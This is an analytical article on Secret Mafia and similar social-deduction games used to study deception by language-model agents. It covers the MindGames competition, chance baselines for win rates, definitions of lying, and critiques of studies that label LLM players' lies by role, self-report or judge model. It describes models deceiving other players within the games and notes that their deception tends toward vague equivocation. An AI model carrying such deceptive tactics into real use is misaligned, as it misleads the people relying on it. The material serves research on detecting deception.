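# Secret Mafia as a test of sustained deception in language-model agents

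## The rules of Secret Mafia and how language models play it

Secret Mafia is a text-based version of the party game Mafia for six players. Two of them secretly belong to a mafia and try to pass as ordinary townspeople while the group talks, accuses and votes. The game is part of TextArena, an open-source library of games that language models can play against one another or against people. In 2025 it was one of four games in MindGames, a competition at NeurIPS, a major annual machine learning conference. The organisers chose it to test "sustained deception under partial observability" (Wang, Thöni, Kempinski and colleagues, 2026, *MINDGAMES*). A mafia player has to keep the others believing something false over many turns, and each player sees only part of the state of the game.

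Dimitry Davidoff devised the party game Mafia at Moscow State University in the 1980s. Many people know it as Werewolf, with werewolves in place of the mafia. It was already a common parlour game when Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) analysed it mathematically in *Mafia*. Early language-model studies covered several games of this kind. Zelai Xu and colleagues (2023) trained agents for Werewolf, and Jonathan Light and colleagues (2023) built AvalonBench around the related board game Avalon. Suma Bailis and colleagues (2024) created Werewolf Arena, and Byunghwa Yoo and Kyung-Joong Kim (2024) studied Mafia itself.

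### Roles, nights and days

At the start, the software secretly assigns six roles. Two players are mafia, and each learns who the other is. The remaining four are on the town side: a detective, a doctor and two villagers with no special powers. Each town player knows only their own role.

The game opens at night, when only the mafia, the doctor and the detective act. The two mafia agree on someone to kill. The doctor picks a player to protect, and if the mafia have picked the same one, nobody dies. The detective picks a player and learns which side that player is on. Arya, Anish and Ranjan (2026) explain in *Revac*, their account of an agent they built for the competition, that these choices are hidden from the other players. The doctor can apparently protect itself, since in one match they describe, the real doctor explained a night without a death by saying it had done so.

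During the day, all surviving players talk and then vote to eliminate a suspect. They may report what they know, make up evidence, and accuse or defend other players. Night follows, and the cycle repeats until one side wins. The town wins when both mafia players are out of the game, and the mafia win as soon as they equal or outnumber the surviving town players.

With six players, these conditions mean that the town can lose through a single wrong vote on the first day. If the mafia kill someone on the first night, three town players and two mafia are left. If the players then vote out a town member, two of each remain and the mafia win.

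Neither *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) nor the organisers of MindGames state how many rounds of talk come before a vote, what happens after a tied vote, or whether the game announces a dead player's role. These details matter for measuring deception, because more talk means more statements that a liar has to keep consistent, and revealing a dead player's role lets the survivors check what that player claimed. Announcing the role of the player eliminated on the first day would make no difference if the mafia killed someone on the first night and the game continues after the elimination. The eliminated player must then have been mafia, because otherwise the mafia would already have won.

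### What an agent reads and writes

Each player in Secret Mafia is a language-model agent, meaning a model together with the prompts, memory and code that let it read the game's messages and answer with moves. TextArena's software stores the full state of the game, including hidden roles, and sends the acting player a text description of the part that player may see. The agent replies with text, the software updates the state, and the next player's turn begins. At night, only roles with a night action get a turn. The mafia share a private channel, while villagers see only the public discussion and the announcements of who is out.

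Wang and colleagues reproduce the first message to a mafia player. It gives the player's number, role and team, the names of its teammates and a few lines of rules, followed by the night's task: "Night has fallen. Mafia, agree on a victim." It then lists the valid targets, which exclude the two mafia. The agent replies with a player's name in square brackets, [Player 0]. Votes by day are also bracketed, but use only a number, such as [4]. In these messages, "villager" means anyone on the town side, including the doctor and the detective.

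Daytime speech, by contrast, is free text, which creates a problem that human players do not have. Guertler and Cheng (2025) point out in *MindGames (NeurIPS 2025 Competition)* that an agent's full output in conversational games becomes part of what the next players read. If an agent writes out its reasoning about how to protect its mafia partner and does not remove it before answering, it reveals its partner to the other players. Guertler and colleagues had already noticed such information leaks in TextArena games, where reasoning models sometimes gave away their cards or roles. Agents can also make invalid moves, which are outputs that the game cannot read or that its rules forbid, such as an attempt to protect a player who is already dead. Invalid moves were frequent enough in 2025 to distort the rankings.

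The only reward comes at the end of the game, when the winning side receives +1. No earlier reward shows whether a lie succeeded or an accusation was correct, so anyone training an agent on this signal has to work out from the final result which of perhaps a dozen statements and votes decided the game.

Revac, an agent built by Arya and colleagues, for example, uses separate calls to a language model to analyze the game and to act. The first call reads the game so far and writes a private review, which points out contradictions and estimates the probability of each role for each player. The second call takes the same log and the review and produces the public statement or the vote. A memory module keeps a summary of every player's claims and votes between turns, along with a graph of who has accused, defended or voted against whom. The last version added a step that picks a tone, such as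 aggressive when a suspect looks weakly defended or withdrawn when the agent itself is under suspicion. The developers built all of this with prompts and code around a general-purpose model, which they did not train for the game.

### An example game

The following game is invented, but it starts from the real opening message described above, in which players 2 and 5 are mafia and the first choice of victim is player 0.

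| Player | Role | Side | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Villager | Town | Dies on the first night |
| 1 | Detective | Town | Dies on the second night |
| 2 | Mafia | Mafia | Loses the vote on the first day |
| 3 | Doctor | Town | Survives |
| 4 | Villager | Town | Survives |
| 5 | Mafia | Mafia | Loses the vote on the second day |

On the first night, players 2 and 5 agree to kill player 0. Player 3, the doctor, has no information yet and protects player 4. Player 1, the detective, investigates player 2 and learns that player 2 is mafia. By morning, player 0 is dead and has not had a chance to speak.

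Player 1 opens the day with a role claim, a public statement of one's role. It says that it is the detective and that player 2 is mafia. Both claims are true. Player 2 replies that it is the real detective and that its own investigation showed player 1 to be mafia. Player 5 says it is a villager and finds player 2 more believable. Player 3 leans towards believing player 1 but doesn't reveal that it is the doctor, since a known doctor is an obvious target the following night.

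Players 1 and 3 vote against player 2, and players 2 and 5 vote against player 1, so player 4 has the deciding vote. Player 4 is a villager who has heard players 1 and 2 each claim to be the detective and accuse the other, and cannot check either claim. If player 4 votes with the mafia, the detective is eliminated and the mafia wins, because only two town players remain against two mafia. Player 4 votes against player 2, who is mafia.

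The game continues, so the remaining players can work out that player 2 was mafia. On the second night player 5, now the only mafia member left, kills player 1. Player 3, the doctor, could have prevented this, but expected the mafia to avoid such an obvious victim and protected player 4 again.

Three players remain on the second day. Another wrong vote would leave one town player and one mafia player, and the mafia would win. Player 5 still calls itself a villager. To explain its vote against the detective, whom the mafia then killed, it says that player 2 fooled it. It accuses player 3 of being the second mafia member, and player 3 truthfully answers that it is the doctor. Player 4 again has the deciding vote and no proof, but it now has a voting record to consider. On the first day, player 3 voted with the detective and player 5 voted with the mafia. Players 3 and 4 vote out player 5, and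 the town wins.

### The MindGames competition

*The MindGames Challenge*, NeurIPS's official description of the competition, lists gaps in language models' ability to model beliefs, detect deception, coordinate under uncertainty and plan over long interactions. The organisers call this whole group of abilities "theory of mind", a term psychologists use for the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. The competition drew 944 agents from 76 teams across its four games.

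Three of the games formed a Generalization Track. In Colonel Blotto, two players divide troops among battlefields without seeing each other's choices. In a three-player version of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, players alternate between chatting and privately deciding whether to cooperate or defect. Codenames is a word-association game for two teams of two. Secret Mafia was the only game in the Social Deduction Track, because the organisers thought that deception and deduction needed a separate assessment. TextArena allows between 5 and 15 players in Secret Mafia, and the competition fixed the number at six.

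Each track had two divisions. The Unlimited division was open to any model, including closed commercial ones. The Efficient division admitted only small models whose weights anyone can download. Yao (2025), in *Neurips 2025 Competition (Call for Participation)*, put the limit at 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), whereas Wang and colleagues later gave it as 9 billion. Most of the leading Efficient entries ran on Qwen3-8B. Leading Secret Mafia entries in the Unlimited division used versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. These models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

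Stage I ran from July 7 to October 7, 2025, as an open online ladder. Teams could enter an agent at any time, watch it play, repair it and enter it again. A server matched agents for games and rated them with TrueSkill, which updates its estimate of each player's skill after every game. To keep the queue moving, the organisers added their own baseline agents. Some entrants' ratings rose through repeated wins over the weaker baselines, which is one reason the organisers did not treat the ladder as the final result. To qualify for the next stage in Secret Mafia, an agent had to play at least 15 games between September 23 and October 7.

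Stage II, from October 24 to November 10, was the final evaluation. The organisers froze the submissions, reset the ratings and required at least 50 games of Secret Mafia from each agent. They ran the Efficient agents themselves, in one shared pool over three days. Unlimited agents played on the live server over two weekends, mostly against other teams' entries, with baselines at fixed ratings as reference opponents. The number of different models playing Secret Mafia fell from 399 in Stage I to 55 in Stage II.

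The organisers later released the games as a public dataset. It holds 6,214 games of Secret Mafia (5,332 from Stage I and 882 from Stage II) out of 29,571 for the whole competition. Secret Mafia makes up about a fifth of the games but 43 per cent of the text, because so much of the game is talk. Each entry covers one player in one game and includes every message the player received, every answer it gave, the models behind the other players, the final rewards and the reason the game ended.

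The dataset has gaps that matter for research on deception. A player who never took a turn has no entry, so player 0 in the example above would be missing. The dataset has entries for 34,359 of the 37,284 seats in 6,214 six-player games. The organisers also discarded games in which an agent ran out of time. More important, the entries contain the answers agents submitted but not the private reasoning that led to them. A researcher can see that player 2's claim to be the detective was false by comparing it with the role in player 2's opening message, but can only infer whether the agent believed it was false at the time.

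## Partial observability, and what chance alone would produce

A game is partially observable when each player sees only part of its true state. *MINDGAMES* models this with a hidden state and an observation function for each player. The state, s, is what the software tracks. In Secret Mafia, this is who is still alive, who holds which role, and whether it is day or night. Player i's observation function, Ωᵢ(s), turns the state into the text that player i receives. The functions differ, so players can receive different texts from the same state. In the example game above, player 2 read that player 5 was its teammate, while player 4, a villager, read only its own role. Player 4 would have read the same text if the mafia had been players 1 and 3.

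Randomness is different from partial observability. In backgammon, nobody can predict the dice, but both players see the whole board. In Secret Mafia, the main random event is the dealing of roles, which happens before anyone acts. Most players stay uncertain because the software doesn't show them everyone's role, and two players know more than the rest. This makes lying possible, since a player can mislead others about a role it already holds but has no inside knowledge of a future dice roll.

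Simultaneous moves also hide information, but only briefly. In Colonel Blotto, the software reveals both players' troop allocations after each round, and the players have no channel for discussing their plans. Secret Mafia instead hides players' identities, which stay the same for the whole game while everyone argues about them.

### What each side knows

A villager starts out knowing only its own role. The two mafia are among the other five players, who form 10 possible pairs. The mafia can kill only town players, so the first night's death leaves the villager with four suspects and six possible pairs. Each suspect belongs to three of those pairs. Before any discussion, the chance that a given suspect is mafia has therefore risen from 2/5 to 1/2.

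The detective is better off, with only three possible mafia pairs to consider in either of two cases. If it has found a mafia player, the partner is one of three other survivors. If it has cleared a town player who lived through the night, the two mafia are among the remaining three survivors. A doctor can also learn that another player is on the town side if it protects that player and nobody dies, because the mafia must have attacked the protected player.

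The two mafia players know who the mafia pair is, and so which side everyone is on, but they do not know which of the other four players are the doctor and the detective. Knowing the sides helps them at night and in every vote, but it makes discussion harder because they have to talk as if they did not know. A mafia player has to express doubts about people it knows to be innocent, give only reasons that a villager could have, and treat its partner as a possible suspect.

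Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, points out that a mafia member can in principle always copy what a citizen would do in the debate and the vote, because each mafia member knows more than any citizen. The argument holds only if players' behaviour doesn't reveal their side. Migdał gives the example of a player who turns red when accused. Votes can also reveal the mafia, even in text games. *The maths of Mafia*, an article in the mathematics magazine *Chalkdust*, describes a group exactly the size of the mafia whose members always vote the same way and never against each other. In the Werewolf games of *SocialGym* (2026), a benchmark of social games, GPT-5-mini showed a similar pattern, casting 58 votes as a werewolf and none against its partner. A player who did not know who the werewolves were would probably have voted against that partner now and then.

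### What happens if everyone votes at random

To see how much the rules alone affect the outcome, suppose talk carries no information, the detective reports nothing, and the doctor never saves anyone. Every vote then removes a random survivor.

1. On the first night the mafia kill a town player, which leaves three town players and two mafia.
2. The first vote removes a mafia player with probability 2/5. Otherwise two of each side remain and the mafia win.
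3. If the game goes on, the last mafia player kills another town player. Two town players and one mafia player are left.
4. The second vote removes the mafia player with probability 1/3. Otherwise the mafia win.

The town has to be right both times, so it wins with probability 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15, or about 13 per cent, and the mafia win the other 87 per cent.

Migdał's general formula gives the same answer. Let w(n, m) be the mafia's chance of winning when n players, m of them mafia, are about to vote. Then

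w(n, m) = (n − m)/n × w(n − 2, m) + m/n × w(n − 2, m − 1).

The first term covers a vote that removes a citizen, and the second covers a vote that removes a mafia member. The number of players drops by two each round because a night kill follows the vote. For five players with two mafia, the mafia's chance of winning is 3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 2/3 = 13/15.

Random voting is the right assumption for a game without special roles, because Braverman and colleagues proved that the town cannot do better against mafia who play perfectly. As long as the town has a majority, it can force a random elimination. Everyone names a number at the same moment, the sum determines which player is chosen, and all town members vote for that player. If the mafia behave exactly like citizens, any other plan will also eliminate a random player. So when a six-player town wins clearly more than 13 per cent of its games, either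 the detective and the doctor have helped or the mafia have given themselves away.

### Saves, voting together and a trusted detective

If the votes are random, a single save by the doctor lowers the town's chance of winning. Suppose nobody dies on the first night. Six players then vote, and they eliminate a mafia player with probability 1/3 instead of 2/5. If they miss, three town players face two mafia, and the town loses when the next kill makes the sides equal. If they succeed, the next kill leaves three town players and one mafia player, and the second vote succeeds with probability 1/4. If that vote misses, the town loses after one more night. The town's chance of winning is therefore 1/3 × 1/4, or about 8 per cent, unless the doctor saves somebody again.

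Migdał found this odd-even effect in the game generally. An extra player makes each vote less likely to hit the mafia, and one extra player is not enough for the town to survive another mistake. Two saves can provide enough extra players, which makes up for most of the loss. If the doctor protects a random living player every night, itself included, the town wins 13.0 per cent of games, against 13.3 per cent with no saves. The town could avoid the damage if it were allowed to eliminate nobody. In *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, Brand (2026) shows that in a game with one mafia member and no detective, citizens should skip the first vote when the number of players is even. But in Secret Mafia, as *MINDGAMES* describes it, the vote has to name a surviving player. A save therefore helps the town mainly through what the doctor learns from it.

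The mafia gain more from voting together. Suppose both vote for the same town player, each of the three town players votes at random for someone else, and ties are broken at random. A mafia player can then be voted out on the first day only if at least two town votes land on the same mafia member, and even then there may be a tie. The probability of voting out a mafia player that day falls from 40 per cent to 9/64, or 14 per cent. On the second day the surviving mafia player has no partner, so the chance is 1/3 as before, and the town wins fewer than 5 per cent of games overall. The town can counter this by voting together as well, since it has three votes to the mafia's two.

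The detective pulls the other way, provided the town believes it. As a rough guide, leave the doctor out again and assume that the detective checks a random player on the first night, that the mafia kill at random that night, and that a detective who survives can somehow prove its role. The town then wins in one of four ways:

- The detective survives, with probability 3/4, and has found a mafia player, with probability 2/5. The first vote is certain to succeed. The remaining mafia player kills the detective, and the last vote succeeds with probability 1/3. This contributes 1/10.
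- The detective survives and has cleared a town player who is also alive. Two of the three remaining suspects are mafia, so the first vote succeeds with probability 2/3. After the detective's death, the cleared player has to choose between two suspects. This contributes another 1/10.
- The detective survives but the player it cleared is the one who died. This contributes 1/40.
- The detective dies on the first night and the votes are random. This contributes 1/30.

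Together these come to 31/120, or about 26 per cent, and the figure would be higher if the doctor protected the known detective on the second night. A mafia player who falsely claims to be the detective, as player 2 does in the example game, can take away much of the advantage the real detective would give the town.

### Reading win rates against chance

If everyone voted at random, the mafia would win 87 per cent of games without fooling anyone, so a high mafia win rate is weak evidence of skill at deception. The organisers of MindGames found that agents won more often as mafia, and one team, RLGaming, reported that its agent won 88 to 96 per cent of its mafia games. The lower end of that range is almost the same as the rate for random voting. A low mafia win rate is also hard to interpret, because it may come from clumsy lying or from a detective whom the others believed.

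The game is also short. Without saves, tied votes or players dropping out for invalid moves, there are at most two votes. If the votes are random, the first one ends 60 per cent of games, and games average 1.4 votes. A mafia player usually has to keep up its false identity through one or two rounds of discussion, so researchers have very few decisions per game by which to judge whether it succeeded.

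An agent's overall win rate needs a reference point as well, and 50 per cent is usually the wrong one. Suppose the mafia win a share m of all games. Each game has two mafia seats, which win with probability m, and four town seats, which win with probability 1 − m. Players who died earlier share their side's result. The average seat therefore wins

(2m + 4(1 − m)) / 6 = (2 − m) / 3.

The average seat's win rate is one half only if the two sides win equally often. If the mafia win 87 per cent of games, the average seat wins 38 per cent, and an agent that wins half its games over an ordinary mix of roles is well above average.

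| Assumptions | Town wins | Mafia win | Average seat wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random votes, no saves | 13.3% | 86.7% | 37.8% |
| Random votes, doctor protects at random | 13.0% | 87.0% | 37.7% |
| Random votes, one save on the first night only | 8.3% | 91.7% | 36.1% |
| Mafia vote together, town votes scatter | 4.7% | 95.3% | 34.9% |
| Detective whom the town believes, no doctor | 25.8% | 74.2% | 41.9% |

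The formula assumes that an agent is mafia in a third of its games. Over 50 games, the minimum in Stage II, that means about 17 games as mafia, but 20 would not be unusual. With random votes, the extra mafia games would raise an agent's expected win rate from 38 to 43 per cent. The released dataset adds a smaller bias because the early victims missing from it were all on the town side. When the mafia win most games, the average win rate over the recorded players is therefore slightly too high.

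After a first-night death, a group voting at random removes a mafia player 40 per cent of the time, but a single villager voting at random names one half the time, because it does not vote for itself. *SocialGym* calculates chance for single votes in this way, as the share of the other living players who are werewolves. GPT-5-mini's votes on the village side named a werewolf 77 per cent of the time, against a chance rate of 39 per cent. This large margin grew as the game went on, with the model naming a werewolf in 73 per cent of votes on the first day and 86 per cent on the second. But these villages included a seer, who can check players as the detective does, so the margin does not measure how well the models detected lies.

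The number of players also affects how often random guessing succeeds. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) used an automatic detector to guess who the mafia were in games played by language models and in games played by people. The detector's success rate was 52.27 per cent for the models' games and 58.62 per cent for the human ones. Random guessing would have scored 37.77 and 40.29 per cent, because the games differed slightly in size. The results suggest that the models hid better, but about two and a half of the six points between models and people come from the number of players. The figure of 37.77 per cent is the chance of naming at least one mafia member when picking two players out of ten. Among the five survivors of a first night in Secret Mafia, the same method would succeed 70 per cent of the time.

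*Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (2026) uses the random game as a baseline for larger groups of language-model agents. It measures how far each elimination departs from a random one and calculates how that difference affects wins. The same advantage per vote adds more wins in a larger group, so win rates from games of different sizes are not directly comparable.

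### Why one detective matters so much in large games

Braverman and colleagues found that in a game without detectives, the mafia has an even chance of winning when its size is proportional to the square root of the number of players. Their simulations put the constant at about 0.64, so about 64 mafia members would have even odds in a group of 10,000.

Two players leave in each round, but only the vote can remove a mafia member, so when the group shrinks by one per cent, the mafia shrink by about half a per cent. When a quarter of the players are left, half of the mafia remain. If M mafia start among R players, about M√(r/R) remain when r players are left, and they make up half the group once r falls to 4M²/R. If M is much larger than √R, this happens while the group is still big, and the mafia are almost certain to win. If M is much smaller, the town will probably have caught the last of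 them before then. When M is close to √R, the sides become equal only when a handful of players are left, and a few lucky or unlucky votes decide the game.

The square root arises because the town acts in only half of the rounds, counting day and night separately. If it voted in one round out of three, the balance would lie near the cube root. Braverman and colleagues conjectured this generalisation, and *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) proved it.

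Adding a single detective raises the number of mafia needed for a balanced game from roughly the square root of the number of players to a fixed share of them. Without a detective, a mafia of one per cent would almost certainly win a large enough game, but with one, both sides keep a real chance however large the group becomes. The detective helps more by clearing citizens than by catching mafia. It will probably die long before it has found every mafia member, but by then it may have checked a fixed share of all the players. In the strategy that Braverman and colleagues analyse, the detective sends an encrypted list of the citizens it has cleared to everyone on the list, then asks the group to vote the detective out. Its death confirms its role, so the players on the list know they can trust each other and can coordinate their votes in secret, much as the mafia coordinate their kills. To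 beat them, the mafia need numbers comparable to the list. The mafia always have some chance, because they may happen to kill the detective early.

Very little of this carries over to six players. The proof covers large groups in which the mafia make up less than 1/49 of the players, so two mafia would need a group of at least 99. The citizens must also be able to vote anonymously and write to each other privately, but Secret Mafia allows neither and gives the town side only public discussion. The random draw requires everyone to name a number at the same moment. In TextArena, agents speak in turn, so a mafia player who spoke last could choose a number that made the sum point to a town player.

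Sacrificing the detective would also be disastrous, because after a death on the first night the town has no member to spare. Braverman and colleagues also describe a strategy that needs no private messages, in which the detective publishes its list once it has cleared more than half of the survivors. That strategy still ends with the group voting out the detective to confirm the list, so it fails for the same reason. A detective in Secret Mafia gets one check before the first vote and at most two before the second, and it has to persuade the others by talking.

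Brand has since found the best possible strategies for a game with one detective and one mafia member. These also rely on cryptography, which lets the detective prove that several anonymous messages came from the same player. If the mafia member poses as a villager, nobody disputes the real detective's claim. If it poses as the detective, everyone except the two claimants must be honest, and in a game of five or more players the town can vote out one claimant and then the other if necessary. The optimality proof does not extend to two mafia members, since one can claim to be the detective while the other poses as a villager. Players 2 and 5 did this in the example game, where the town had no spare vote for trying both claimants in turn. The best strategies for games with two mafia members remain an open problem.

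## What counts as a lie, and how single statements are scored

The mafia can win without fooling anyone, so researchers who want to know how much an agent lies, and in what way, have to look at its individual statements. They need a definition that separates lies from mistakes and a way to find out what the speaker believed.

### Lies, misleading truths and honest mistakes

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying. On the traditional definition, laid out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a lie is a statement the speaker believes is false, made to someone else with the intention that they believe it.

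Under this definition, a lie does not have to be false, and nobody has to believe it. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade is in the cemetery and the guards catch him. The prisoner lied, although what he said was true. Someone who says something false but believes it has made an honest mistake.

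A speaker can also mislead with the truth. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino that week. She answers, correctly, that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, and leaves out that she went on a date with him the night before. Mary has tried to deceive John but has not lied, because she believes what she said. Leaving something out is not a lie, since lying requires a statement. Silence counts as a statement only if people have agreed in advance that it does, as when jurors who don't raise their hands are taken to have answered no.

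Deception, unlike lying, has to succeed. On one common definition, a person deceives someone by intentionally causing them to believe, or keep believing, something false that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. People can do this with a lie or a misleading truth, but also without stating anything, such as by asking a question, wearing a wedding ring while unmarried or staying silent. Researchers can therefore label a statement as a lie or an attempt to deceive, but to find out whether the attempt worked, they have to separately measure what the listeners believed afterwards.

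The philosopher Thomas Carson argues that two hardened negotiators who misstate their final price to each other do not lie, because each knows that the other does the same and neither vouches for the figure. Players of Secret Mafia also expect some false claims, but the town side does not know which claims are false, and a mafia player who says it is a villager wants the others to take it for an honest player. Its claim is therefore a lie on the traditional definition, whether or not lying is morally acceptable in a game that permits it.

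The other dispute is about who can be lied to. The traditional definition requires the speaker to believe that the listener is a person who can understand the statement, which excludes robots as listeners. Some philosophers reject this condition. Taken strictly, the condition would mean that language models playing each other never lie, so research on these games has to drop it. Researchers also need a workable proxy for what a language model believes.

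### Five moments in the example game

In the earlier example game, players 2 and 5 are mafia, player 3 is the doctor and player 4 is a villager. The table adds a few remarks to that game.

| What happens | Does the speaker believe it? | Lie? | Attempt to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 5 (mafia) says "I am a villager" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Player 5 (mafia) says "Player 3 voted against player 2", to suggest that player 3 was abandoning a partner | Yes | No | Yes |
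| Player 4 (villager) says "Player 3 is mafia" | Yes, wrongly | No | No |
| Player 3 (doctor) says "I am not the doctor" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Player 5 (mafia) says nothing about having killed player 1 | There is no statement | No | Yes, if it stays silent to keep its cover |

Player 5's remark about the vote is accurate, and an honest player could have said the same thing. It is misleading because player 5 knows that player 3 voted against player 2 for the ordinary reason, yet offers the vote as evidence of something else. Player 4's accusation is false, but player 4 doesn't have the information to know that.

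The doctor's denial is a lie, meant as protection from the mafia. It hurts the town, because player 3 admits to being the doctor on the second day and then has to explain the contradiction. If player 3 had said "I am a villager" instead, whether that was a lie would depend on what "villager" means. The game's own messages use the word for everyone on the town side, so the doctor could believe the sentence and still expect the others to think it meant a player with no special role.

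Player 5's silence about killing player 1 is the hardest case because it looks identical to a real villager's silence. According to the encyclopedia, people disagree about whether allowing someone to keep a false belief is deception. But player 5 withholds a confession because it would end player 4's trust.

Researchers therefore cannot tell from a speaker's role alone whether a statement is a lie. If they marked every mafia statement as a lie and every town-side statement as honest, they would be right about player 5's role claim and player 4's accusation but wrong about the other three statements.

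### Word-level cues to a speaker's role

Role labels are still tempting because every game log contains them and nobody has to judge individual statements. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) used them to look for differences in wording. They collected 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. Players with special powers have different things to talk about, so the main comparison covered only ordinary wolves (1,394 statements) and ordinary villagers (1,791). For each statement, they counted words from 12 categories, such as certainty or aggression, and adjusted for the model and statement length.

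Wolves used more words expressing certainty and more words expressing uncertainty, by 0.074 and 0.072 dictionary matches per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each difference is roughly one extra match in 1,350 tokens, far too small to identify a lie in any one statement. Wolves also scored lower on aggression.

Emotional language separated wolves from other players most clearly, but the difference depended almost entirely on one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"), which the dictionary counts as a sign of emotion. One wolf, for example, used it to call two matching reports "too much of a coincidence". Without *tai*, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002. People who rated 392 of the statements found the wolves more emotional and more prone to overexplaining, but their emotion ratings were only weakly correlated with the word counts (0.157), so the two mostly measured different things.

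In another test, six models wrote speeches for 200 moments in the recorded games when a villager had been about to speak. Each model wrote one version as a villager and one as a wolf told to talk like a villager. Both versions followed the same conversation, but the wolf versions had 0.164 more matches per 100 tokens for words expressing certainty. The prompt changed both the identity and the goal, so the test cannot show which caused the shift.

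Cui and colleagues used each speaker's assigned role as the ground truth and did not check whether any statement was true. They present their results as differences between roles. Wolves know who their partners are and have different aims from the other players, which can affect their wording even when they tell the truth. Five language models guessed a speaker's side from one statement and were right 61 to 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for chance, but this measures only how well they recognise wolves.

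### Asking the speaker

A more direct method is to ask the model that made the statement. Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) did this in *WOLF*, using 100 games of Werewolf, each with four villagers, two werewolves, a doctor and a seer. After each public statement, the speaker privately reported whether the statement was deceptive, how confident it was in that answer, and its reasons, which were meant to separate deliberate deception from confusion. For a deceptive statement, it also chose a type: omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The other players then judged the same statement, and the researchers scored those judgments against the speaker's report.

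Their headline result is that werewolves deceived in 31 per cent of their turns, but the detailed results do not fit this. In the breakdown by role, werewolves labelled 56 of 74 statements deceptive (76 per cent), and villagers labelled 107 of 150 (71 per cent). In a breakdown by type of deception, 284 of 710 statements across all roles were deceptive (40 per cent). The abstract gives a count of 7,320 statements (7,230 in the version that Agarwal and colleagues presented at NeurIPS), while the table by role covers 324. None of these rates is a reliable estimate of how often models lie in Werewolf.

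The villagers' 71 per cent shows a problem with the label, because villagers have no secret role to protect and little reason to deceive anyone. Agarwal and colleagues explain that many villagers reported hedging or cautious omissions. Neither is a lie on the traditional definition, and a villager who hedges because it is unsure is not trying to deceive.

The same problem affects the scores for detecting deception. The paper reports that listeners were 52 per cent accurate, though the counts in its table give 57 per cent. It puts their precision, the share of flagged statements that were deceptive by the speaker's own account, at 71 to 73 per cent. Speakers had labelled 72 per cent of the judged statements deceptive, so a listener who flagged everything would have scored 72 per cent on both measures. Listeners flagged 58 per cent of omissions, 40 per cent of fabrications and 51 per cent of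 the statements that speakers had called truthful, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that listeners catch fabrications more reliably than omissions.

*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) reused the WOLF software but removed the seer and added a jester, which won by getting itself voted out. Three models played 20 games each. The table shows the share of statements that speakers themselves labelled deceptive. It gives ranges because in half of the games the jester could read notes on earlier ones.

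| Model | Villagers | Doctor | Werewolves | Jester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 7–18% | 99–100% | 96–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1–2% | 42–45% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5–7% | 15–30% | 91–97% | 82–93% |

Villagers here reported deception at a rate of 7 per cent or less, compared with 71 per cent in WOLF, although the question was nearly the same and their incentives were similar. Differences in models, prompts or rules may explain the gap. Self-reports from different studies are not comparable without some outside check.

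The doctors behaved much as the five examples suggest. They are on the honest team but have one fact to hide, and they reported deception in up to 45 per cent of their statements. Other players' judgments also matched the speaker's own label least often for doctors, in 65 to 81 per cent of cases. Mittal attributes this to the doctor fitting neither the pattern of an honest villager nor that of a lying wolf.

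The werewolves' figures are harder to believe. DeepSeek-V3.1 labelled all 344 of its werewolf statements deceptive. Every statement may have served the disguise, even accurate ones about who had voted for whom. Or the model may have applied the label just because it was playing a werewolf and werewolves deceive, in which case the self-reports add nothing to the role label. The data can't show which explanation is right.

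There is a similar doubt about the types of deception, because the models may use the labels differently. GPT-4.1 never labelled its deception as fabrication when it played a werewolf or the jester, although a werewolf that claims to be a villager has made something up in the ordinary sense. DeepSeek-V3.1 used that label for about 62 per cent of its jester statements. Mittal concludes that each model has its own style of deceiving.

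A model that lies to other players might also lie in its self-report, or invent an explanation afterwards for something it said for no clear reason. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that repeatedly asking agents to assess their own honesty may also change how they play.

### Asking another model

A judge that isn't playing has no stake in who wins the game. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) used Google's Gemini to classify what players said in 1,100 text-based games of Among Us, in which impostors secretly kill crewmates and the survivors meet to talk and vote. Every player ran on Llama 3.2. Gemini sorted their remarks into falsification (stating something known to be false), concealment (withholding relevant facts) and equivocation (vague or noncommittal language that is technically true but misleading).

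Gemini classified 91.2 per cent of the deceptive remarks as equivocation, 2.2 per cent as falsification and 0.7 per cent as concealment. The rest were missing or unreadable. Milkowski and Weninger conclude that the models mislead by being vague and seldom by stating outright falsehoods. They suggest that safety training discourages open lies more than evasive answers.

The type of deception did not predict who won. Equivocation made up 93.4 per cent of the total in won games and 90.5 per cent in lost ones, and the overall mix of types did not differ significantly (p = 0.22). A regression on the number of remarks of each type also found no significant effect. Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections, which the paper interprets as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections have more meetings, and so more remarks of every kind.

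The classification is open to question. Two people and two models, Gemini and ChatGPT, each labelled 50 remarks to test it. The people agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, Gemini agreed with the people 86 per cent of the time, and Gemini agreed with ChatGPT 64 per cent of the time. These figures are hard to interpret because one label is so common. If the 50 remarks had the same mix of labels as the full set, two coders choosing at random in those proportions would agree about 84 per cent of the time. Gemini also gave the same label in all three of its runs for 87 per cent of the remarks, which shows that it is consistent but not that its labels are correct.

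The list of categories has no entry for honest speech. The paper's example of equivocation is a player saying that it was near Storage but didn't really see what happened. A crewmate who says this may be reporting what it remembers. A judge that has to choose among kinds of deception will label remarks like this deceptive, no matter who makes them.

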